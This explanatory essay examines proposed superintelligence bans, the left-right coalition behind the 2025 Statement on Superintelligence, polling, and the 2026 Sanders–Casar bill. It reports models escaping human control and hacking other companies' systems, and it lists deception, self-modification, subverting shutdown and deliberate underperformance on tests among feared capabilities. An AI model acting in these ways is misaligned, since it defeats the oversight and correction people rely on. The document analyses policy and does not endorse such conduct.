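# Bans on superintelligence, the coalitions behind them, and what earlier technology bans show

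## What a superintelligence ban would forbid, and how to tell whether a ban works

A superintelligence ban is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid anyone from building artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. The proposal reached a wide public in October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by scientists, clergy, celebrities and politicians of left and right. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Governments have banned, or tried to ban, other technologies, including human cloning, chemical weapons and landmines. Those histories are useful for judging the proposal if we separate whether a ban is enacted, whether companies, laboratories and foreign states obey it, and whether it lasts. A ban may hold for years and then collapse once the technology gets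 cheaper or a new government takes office.

### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The Statement similarly describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so the comparison is with the best person at each task. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed at the rest would be superintelligent under the announcement's wording but not the Statement's, so a ban that used the announcement's wording would apply sooner.

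All of these definitions describe a finished system, and legislators can't be sure a model meets them until someone builds it. Draft rules therefore forbid something earlier and easier to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The treaty would halt progress before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains, could take over AI research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute, defines dangerous models more broadly, as any that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one or that someone could modify to do so.

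### Training, compute and self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running software on specialised chips. The software processes enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference.

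Barnett estimates that training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the resulting model takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Once a model exists, a state may have no way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that stopping the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing it afterwards.

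This explains the interest in compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the number of calculations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The upper threshold is low enough that developers had already crossed it before the draft was written. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To catch hidden runs, the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

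A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes a hundred times the permitted compute. It would fall below the threshold in a little over four years at the threefold rate, and in under fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more harmless work and smaller clusters, and if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to reach the capability, limits on compute would stop working altogether. Both proposals would therefore also restrict some research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than forbidding large training runs.

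Recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI that then does the same, would make a ban harder still to enforce. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A government enforcing limits on human researchers can interview them, and would probably notice if a rival's best researchers disappeared into a secret programme. Neither method helps much when models do the research, and those models need only inference hardware. The most important threshold for enforcement may therefore be well short of superintelligence, at the point where AI can do AI research without people.

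### Prohibition, moratorium, pause and licence

A prohibition is a legal ban on developing or using a technology, with or without conditions for lifting it. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, whether scientists adopt it voluntarily or a legislature imposes it. "Pause" has no settled legal meaning, but people mostly use it for a short halt of stated length. Licensing allows the work only with a regulator's approval. Real proposals mix these. The draft treaty combines a prohibition above one threshold with something like licensing below it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses further variants, including a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips.

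The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says in the announcement that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. He has a point about the form, which resembles a licence that nobody can yet earn. But a moratorium with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, whereas this prohibition continues until somebody establishes that both conditions are met, and would be permanent if scientists never agreed. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met.

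Bans also differ in the stage at which they apply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) distinguish agreements that block access to an underlying technology from those that forbid making or stockpiling a weapon, those that cap its numbers, and those that govern only its use in war. A superintelligence ban would apply at the first of these stages, whereas the landmine and chemical weapons treaties dealt with weapons that armies already owned.

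### Five tests

The same questions can be put to any ban, old or proposed:

- Did a legislature or a group of states enact it, and with what exceptions?
- Could anyone detect a violation?
- Did the parties comply?
- How long did it last, and what ended it?
- If the campaign failed to get its ban, did it win something less?

People may obey a ban that was never enacted. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that for centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people widely and wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

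Arms control treaties often do little to detect violations. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each provides, from independent inspection through self-reporting and consultation to none. Nearly 40 per cent provided none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so a superintelligence treaty with inspectors in data centres would go against the recent trend.

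Compliance is a matter of degree. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it restrains what states do, even if some of them cheat, and even if the restraint lasts only until technology or politics changes. That standard is sensible for poison gas, where fewer shells mean fewer deaths, but it suits superintelligence poorly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the quantity built, so that two nuclear plants make about twice the waste of one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a record as good as that of nuclear regulation would still be inadequate.

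Nuclear power also shows why the last test belongs on the list. Italy banned nuclear power. The United States did not, but according to AI Impacts, safety oversight there raised the cost of building a plant tenfold, which gave opponents much of what a ban would have given them.

### Why the record misleads

A ban that passes all these tests may still have achieved very little if nobody wanted the thing it banned. Political scientists debated this problem with treaties in the 1990s, after scholars of international law had found that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than orchestras elsewhere,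 so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the likelihood that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

States choose treaties in much the same way, and a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised what they intended to do anyway. It does not measure what Downs and his co-authors call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut them by 5 per cent holds if each side can threaten two rounds of retaliation, but even the threat of retaliating forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. Deeper promises need heavier punishments, and giving up superintelligence would be a very deep promise for the companies and states now competing to build the most powerful AI.

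Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. An earlier study had found signatories up to 27 per cent less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein found, in records of up to 133 member states from 1967 to 1997, that much of the change came before states signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Their behaviour in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed, so the treaty itself seemed to have little effect.

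The case suits the thesis, since the Fund urged members to drop their restrictions before signing. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), concedes that selection is a real problem but disputes von Stein's statistical method and argues that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. That seems logically right, because evidence of screening reduces the credit due to a treaty without eliminating it. Scharre and Lamberth reach a similar position on weapons. They find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but that it is too simple to say states never give up a useful one.

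The opposite error, undercounting cases of restraint, is harder to see. People remember the arms control treaties that failed, because the weapons exist and have killed people. Weapons that were never built are less well known. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, had plans for a ten-gigaton device, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Maas argues that people forget cases like this, and that when they do recall them, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it has been. Nobody knows how large either error is, so we can't simply subtract one from the other.

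### What the lists of restraint can support

A few researchers have tried to recover the forgotten cases. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates and says that many need much more investigation. The candidates include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. The causes are a mix of cost, bureaucratic feuds, changes of fashion and fear. Some of his explanations look doubtful. He attributes the decline of the early electric car in America to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. He credits moral scruples, treaty commitments or public pressure in only "a few cases", and these are the most relevant to a ban.

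In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts lists valuable technologies that people held back over safety or ethics. American regulators, for instance, barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes fracking, gene drives, human cloning and geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. Grace describes the list as a set of guesses, and says of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that perhaps "these just aren't useful". She also argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy the people who made it, it is as worthless as other machines nobody bothers to build, and no deep economic force is pushing anyone towards it. This may be true, but it helps only if the builders believe it, and if they all did, a ban would be easy to pass and hardly necessary.

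The most careful attempt is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, whose definition excludes technologies that nobody wanted. A case qualifies only if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value and held back because of harms to others. The group looked for cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and its researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost a thousandth as much.

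In its account, people were held back mainly by social norms, which were strongest where enforceable regulation supported them. Scientists had unusual influence early on, both in encouraging restraint and in ending it. A taboo on geoengineering research lasted until the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Blocking the use of a technology also slowed its development. For example, builders of nuclear plants never got the practice that would have made the plants cheaper.

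The main weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that although society would have gained from these technologies, it is unclear that any one company or government could have captured the gain. The real incentive may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies plainly do expect to capture the gain from AI. AI Impacts' catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, also lists ozone-destroying chemicals, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

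The lists show that people sometimes forgo a technology despite real incentives to build it. They cannot show how often this happens, because the collectors were looking for restraint, with AI in mind, and nobody has compiled a matching list of tempting technologies that people did build. Maas warns against much optimism about restraint on AI. Past restraint came more easily when a technology's profits were distant and uncertain, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and in 2022 he judged these features weak or absent in AI.

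Comparing unlike cases closely is more useful than counting similar ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that a precedent can be instructive even when the technologies differ greatly, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Seven groups of earlier bans and moratoria provide enough variety for this comparison. Military value ranges from almost none for human cloning to the highest for nuclear weapons. Some violations are easier to detect than others, since people on the ground can hear a supersonic airliner but a dangerous virus experiment fits inside an ordinary laboratory. Industry could replace the chemicals that destroy ozone, and armies could defend borders without landmines, but no state had a substitute for the atomic bomb. The campaigners included biologists restraining their own field, religious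 conservatives and parts of the left opposing cloning, and charities and middle-sized states opposing landmines. The seven groups also include outright failures, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, which a list of successful restraint would omit.

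## The Statement on Superintelligence and the left-right coalition behind it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that later organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", as Senator Bernie Sanders's office recalls in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The letter drew over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. No government imposed a moratorium, and the companies did not heed the letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Elon Musk had signed it, yet in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's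 *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) named his company xAI among those racing to build such systems.

In 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, collected signatures for a single sentence saying only that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The center explained in a later newsletter that it meant the sentence to establish agreement about the danger, while the pause letter demanded a specific policy on a fixed timetable. It thinks the 2025 Statement does some of both.

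### One sentence and two conditions

The institute released the Statement on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the 2023 letter, which set its limit at GPT-4, the Statement sets no measurable threshold, so a laboratory could not tell from the text whether the prohibition would cover its next model.

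Stuart Russell's argument that the prohibition is a safety requirement and not a ban in the usual sense depends on the first condition. In Hardin's announcement, he points out that the technology's developers see "a significant chance" of human extinction. The second condition fits his argument less well, because even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay until the public accepted it, and people may have other reasons to refuse. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, calls building superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. Proving the machines safe would not resolve his first two objections.

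The signatories may not agree on what "safely" means either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he wants the risk of everyone dying to be very low, though not necessarily zero, before anyone builds superintelligence.

The signatories got more attention than the statement's wording. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House. Hardin also lists Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* adds seven former members of Congress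 from both parties and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are building the technology.

The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch and almost 65,000 within weeks. Its count later passed 71,000, more than twice the total for the 2023 letter. That count included 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

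The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the Statement did not explain how a moratorium would work or address how hard it would be to carry out. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to develop the details. Both points seem right. Rice and Bannon could sign the same sentence partly because it does not say who would enforce the prohibition or what to do about China, and anyone drafting a law would have to settle those questions.

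### From the pro-human principles to the Assembly

The institute spent the following months turning the signatories into an organised movement. On 4 March 2026 it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles that came out of a private meeting. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* lists Bannon, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers among the declaration's signatories.

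The declaration covers much more than superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute tested its principles on voters two weeks before the announcement, and the institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the wording. Under these principles, humans should stay in charge of AI, no small group should control it, companies should answer for the harm their systems cause, children should be protected from manipulative chatbots, and AI systems should have no legal rights. One principle repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence almost unchanged. Another would forbid designs that let AI "autonomously self-improve", copy itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. That principle could restrict developers sooner than the prohibition, because it would rule out recursive self-improvement before anyone had built a superintelligence.

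On 15 September 2026 the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly at a hotel near the White House. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports that several hundred people attended. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, spoke just before Bannon. *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) lists other speakers, including Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then quit Anthropic over safety fears, attended as the industry insider. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reports that some leaders of AI companies had endorsed slowing development the weekend before.

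By then the demands were stronger than in October 2025, when the institute's announcement presented the Statement as a call for controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". The Assembly launched a "freeze AI" campaign, with a national walkout planned for 20 October. It also launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations that would lobby state legislatures from January.

### What the members fear

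For Coxon and many of the scientists, the danger is losing control of AI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who is sponsoring a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, shares that fear. In a release from Sanders's office, Casar says Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". The release also cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

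Sanders worries about control too, and at the Assembly he warned that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs" and make it harder for young people to find work. He and Bannon are closest on corporate power. Sanders says a few "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future, and Bannon told the audience that American citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

Religious members tend to talk about humanity's place in the world. Roy told the Assembly that God had given people dominion over the planet. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, makes a similar point in secular terms, saying the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". Other members have narrower grievances. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children from social media and AI. Humans First, a group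 run by the conservative activist Amy Kremer, has organised a 35-stop bus tour against data centres.

A ban on superintelligence would address only some of these fears. If it worked, it would directly address loss of control and prevent the most extreme concentration of power, in which one company owns a system that outperforms everyone. But AI that only matches a competent office worker could still eliminate millions of jobs, and chatbots and data centres already exist. Weingarten's example of progress was an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions that it would protect students' data. Members with goals like hers could get most of what they want from laws that don't restrict the race to superintelligence.

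### Congress, the president and China

*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) described the Assembly's purpose as persuading Congress to act faster. But Bannon said Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down and that "this is going to have to be executive action". Sanders wants legislation, though he too complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. The choice affects how long any restriction would last, because a new president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

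Bannon's approach also depends on President Trump, who had moved in the opposite direction in December 2025 by signing an order to curb state regulation of AI. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* reports that Bannon's group later asked Trump for mandatory testing and government approval of advanced models. That would be a licensing system, which is much weaker than the prohibition called for in the statement Bannon had signed.

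The disagreement over China looks harder to settle. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips, before the United States turns to its own companies. A government could in principle restrict chip sales while negotiating, and scarcer chips might make a Chinese programme easier to limit. But Sanders's plan needs Beijing to agree, and it is hard to see why Beijing would sign a treaty that still left it cut off from the technology.

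The day after the Assembly, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also backed a pause on advanced AI.

### Critics of the alliance

Some of the fiercest criticism came from further left. The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimising fascists and diverting popular anger at Trump into a reactionary movement. It singled out Kremer, whose earlier organisation had put on the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. For socialists who regard Bannon as a greater danger than AI, agreement about superintelligence cannot justify sharing a stage with him. Sanders answered that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, a defence that works only if the alliance stays limited to AI.

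The site also calls the institute a lobby funded by the billionaires its speakers denounce. It cites $10 million from Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, in 2021. Donations this large are relevant to judging the institute's independence, but they do not show that the donors direct it, and the institute now campaigns against what Musk's company is doing.

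Another objection is that talk of apocalypse helps the AI industry by making its products sound more powerful than they are and drawing attention away from ordinary harms. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) attributes this view to people who would rather focus on AI's "human-scale impact". The criticism applies more to the Statement than to the Assembly, where speakers spent much of their time on jobs, children and corporate power.

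### How the question changes the answer

Supporters of a ban often cite polls, but the results vary widely with the question asked. The Future of Life Institute released a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette alongside the Statement, and the full survey is published as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute polled again before the March declaration. The AI Policy Institute asked about a broader ban in June 2026, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the questions.

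| Sponsor, date and sample | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed, after reading a description of it | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute, 19–20 February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | "Development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, "with strong public support" | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed, 24% were not sure |
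| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before they "can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| Same poll | A law making it illegal "for the time being" to build AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | The same ban, or mandatory "safety measures and security standards" | 21% chose the ban, 66% the standards |

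In the 2025 survey, 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so the 64 per cent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept the technology once it was safe. Before answering, respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the poll as showing that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5 per cent who chose development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were undecided or content to leave the matter to normal business processes.

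The February poll came closest to the Statement's wording. Voters liked the prohibition, but less than the other principles on human control that the institute tested. Forty-five per cent strongly agreed with the prohibition, compared with 69 per cent for a requirement that operators can promptly shut down powerful systems and 62 per cent for the rule against self-improving and self-copying designs. More people were also unsure about the prohibition than about either of those. The institute showed respondents no argument against the prohibition and no competing policy, which probably made it easier to agree.

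In the June poll, support for the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were asking for a prohibition. It also found that support for banning local data centres fell less, from 57 to 38 per cent, when voters could choose data centres with safety rules instead.

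That interpretation is plausible, but the 21 per cent does not measure support for banning superintelligence. The ban in the question would have outlawed every model better than those of June 2026, including ones far short of superhuman. The standards option was presented as a way to prevent AI from "evading human control", so voters could choose it expecting the main benefit of a ban with fewer drawbacks. None of the AI Policy Institute's paired choices included a ban limited to superintelligence.

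Support for a halt seems to depend less on how the halt is described than on what alternative is offered. The think tank Rethink Priorities used fairly neutral wording to ask about the earlier idea of pausing AI research and estimated 51 per cent support, compared with 58 to 61 per cent in YouGov polls. The 82 per cent result in the June poll also suggests why Russell prefers to talk about a safety requirement. Many people who would not choose a ban agree that companies should prove they can control an AI before they build it.

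The Statement's second condition requires "strong public buy-in" but does not specify how to measure it. A government that wanted to lift the prohibition could commission a poll question that offered strict safety standards as the alternative, while campaigners who wanted to keep it could ask whether companies should be free to build superintelligence with no rules at all.

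## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, twelve days before the Pro-Human Assembly. They introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. Axios describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want the Democrats' potential presidential candidates to treat the ban as a top priority. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought a bill with a similar aim to the House of Commons.

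The Statement on Superintelligence could define its central term loosely because violating it carries no criminal penalty. A criminal law has to define superintelligence clearly enough for an engineer to know in advance whether a project is legal.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The American bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and DeepSeek-R1 falls between the two. The pause would probably cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which outside estimates say took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It would therefore stop work on practically every frontier model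 in the United States.

The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. In effect, a licensing system would replace the pause, and the ban on superintelligence would continue.

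This exit condition has no date, and it gives a president considerable control over how long the pause lasts. A president who wanted AI companies back at work could quickly staff the department with people from the industry and issue a few lenient rules. Neglecting the department would prolong the pause, which might suit the sponsors because it would give the companies a strong reason to want a working regulator.

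Unlike the Statement's prohibition, the ban on superintelligence has no exit condition and would continue even if scientists and the public came to accept superintelligence. Any later Congress could still repeal or amend the law, so "permanent" means only that the ban has no expiry date.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that Sanders and Casar published on the day of the announcement, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, meaning their dissolution. It likens the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

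### How the definition changed in three weeks

The bill as introduced defines superintelligence more narrowly than the summary does. The summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, while the bill covers only a system that exceeds human performance in most of them. A system that only matched people at everything would be illegal under the summary but not under this part of the bill. The same would be true of a system that exceeded human performance in only thirty domains out of several hundred, if thirty counts as a "broad range".

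Even the narrower wording is a long way from the Statement's:

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | Permanent ban |
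| Bill as introduced, 23 September 2026, as described by Stan | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |

The Statement says "all humans", but the bill refers only to human performance, which could mean an expert's or an average adult's. Exceeding that performance by any margin seems to be enough, and a system could be worse than people at nearly half of all tasks and still qualify as superintelligence.

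Both versions of the American proposal add a second category, for AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, and the bill covers humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment. This category is much closer to what the scientists who signed the Statement fear. It also covers dangerous systems that don't excel at everything, which the first category might miss. But it would be very hard to prove in court that a system belongs in this category. Evaluators can test a model's hacking or long-term planning separately, but nobody can safely test whether it would succeed in disempowering humanity.

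An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government test for superintelligence but would not ban it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, so an excellent program that only answers questions might fall outside it. A vague definition would do less harm in Hawley's bill, where applying it too widely would lead to some unnecessary tests, than in the Sanders and Casar bill, where the same mistake could send somebody to prison.

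### Applying the definition to Astra

OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced his plan. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If it was, it was already superintelligent under the summary published that day, because artificial general intelligence by definition matches people across a broad range of domains.

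The bill's later wording makes the case harder to decide. Suppose a prosecutor had to show that Astra beats people in most domains. The prosecutor could list law, medicine, programming, translation, chemistry and dozens of other subjects in which few people have any training if the comparison were with an average adult, but far fewer if it were with the leading specialist in each field. The defence could list ordinary tasks that people do easily and models sometimes get wrong, such as keeping track of objects in a crowded scene. There is no agreed list of cognitive domains, so the result depends largely on who draws one up. The problem is worse with "tasks" than with "domains", because anyone can divide one task into twenty.

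Congress could fix part of this by naming the comparison group and telling the new department to publish a set of tests. Published tests would give companies some certainty, but they would go out of date and give companies a reason to make a model perform badly on purpose. The ban would also change what executives say, because a remark like Brockman's, which was good advertising in September 2026, would be evidence for the prosecution under the bill.

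Based on the wording, I think Astra would be a borderline case under the first category and more likely to be restricted by the rest of the bill.

### The six precursor characteristics

The bill would ban superintelligence and any system that displays at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In November 2026, Del Schlangen described two more in the libertarian magazine Reason: the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which is first on the list, and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying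 such a system, and deployment includes a company's internal use of a model.

Covering internal use makes sense if the aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory could improve its models for months without releasing any of them. Covering possession may be harder to defend, because anybody who has downloaded the weights of a capable open model possesses it, including a student who doesn't know what it can do.

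Schlangen's main objection is that the list covers models people already use. He quotes the sponsors' September press release, in which they warn that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. He argues that if they are right, their bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories have already built.

He seems to be right about hacking, given the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted. The deception test is even easier to fail, if Roll Call's paraphrase of the bill is accurate, because any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email or bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans. Programming assistants can also edit the files that control their own behaviour, which arguably counts as modifying their own functions.

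The case of AI research is harder to judge. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounted for more than half of the extra speed, its greater use made progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been. A court might or might not consider that "greatly" accelerating research.

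Schlangen thinks the argument over "greatly" is unnecessary because "automate" has no such qualifier. That is less certain than he suggests, because automating the process of AI research could mean doing all of it without people, a much stricter test than automating some of the steps. American courts are supposed to resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so they might choose the narrower reading. A company would take a considerable risk by relying on that, particularly when the sponsors have said publicly that current models meet the description.

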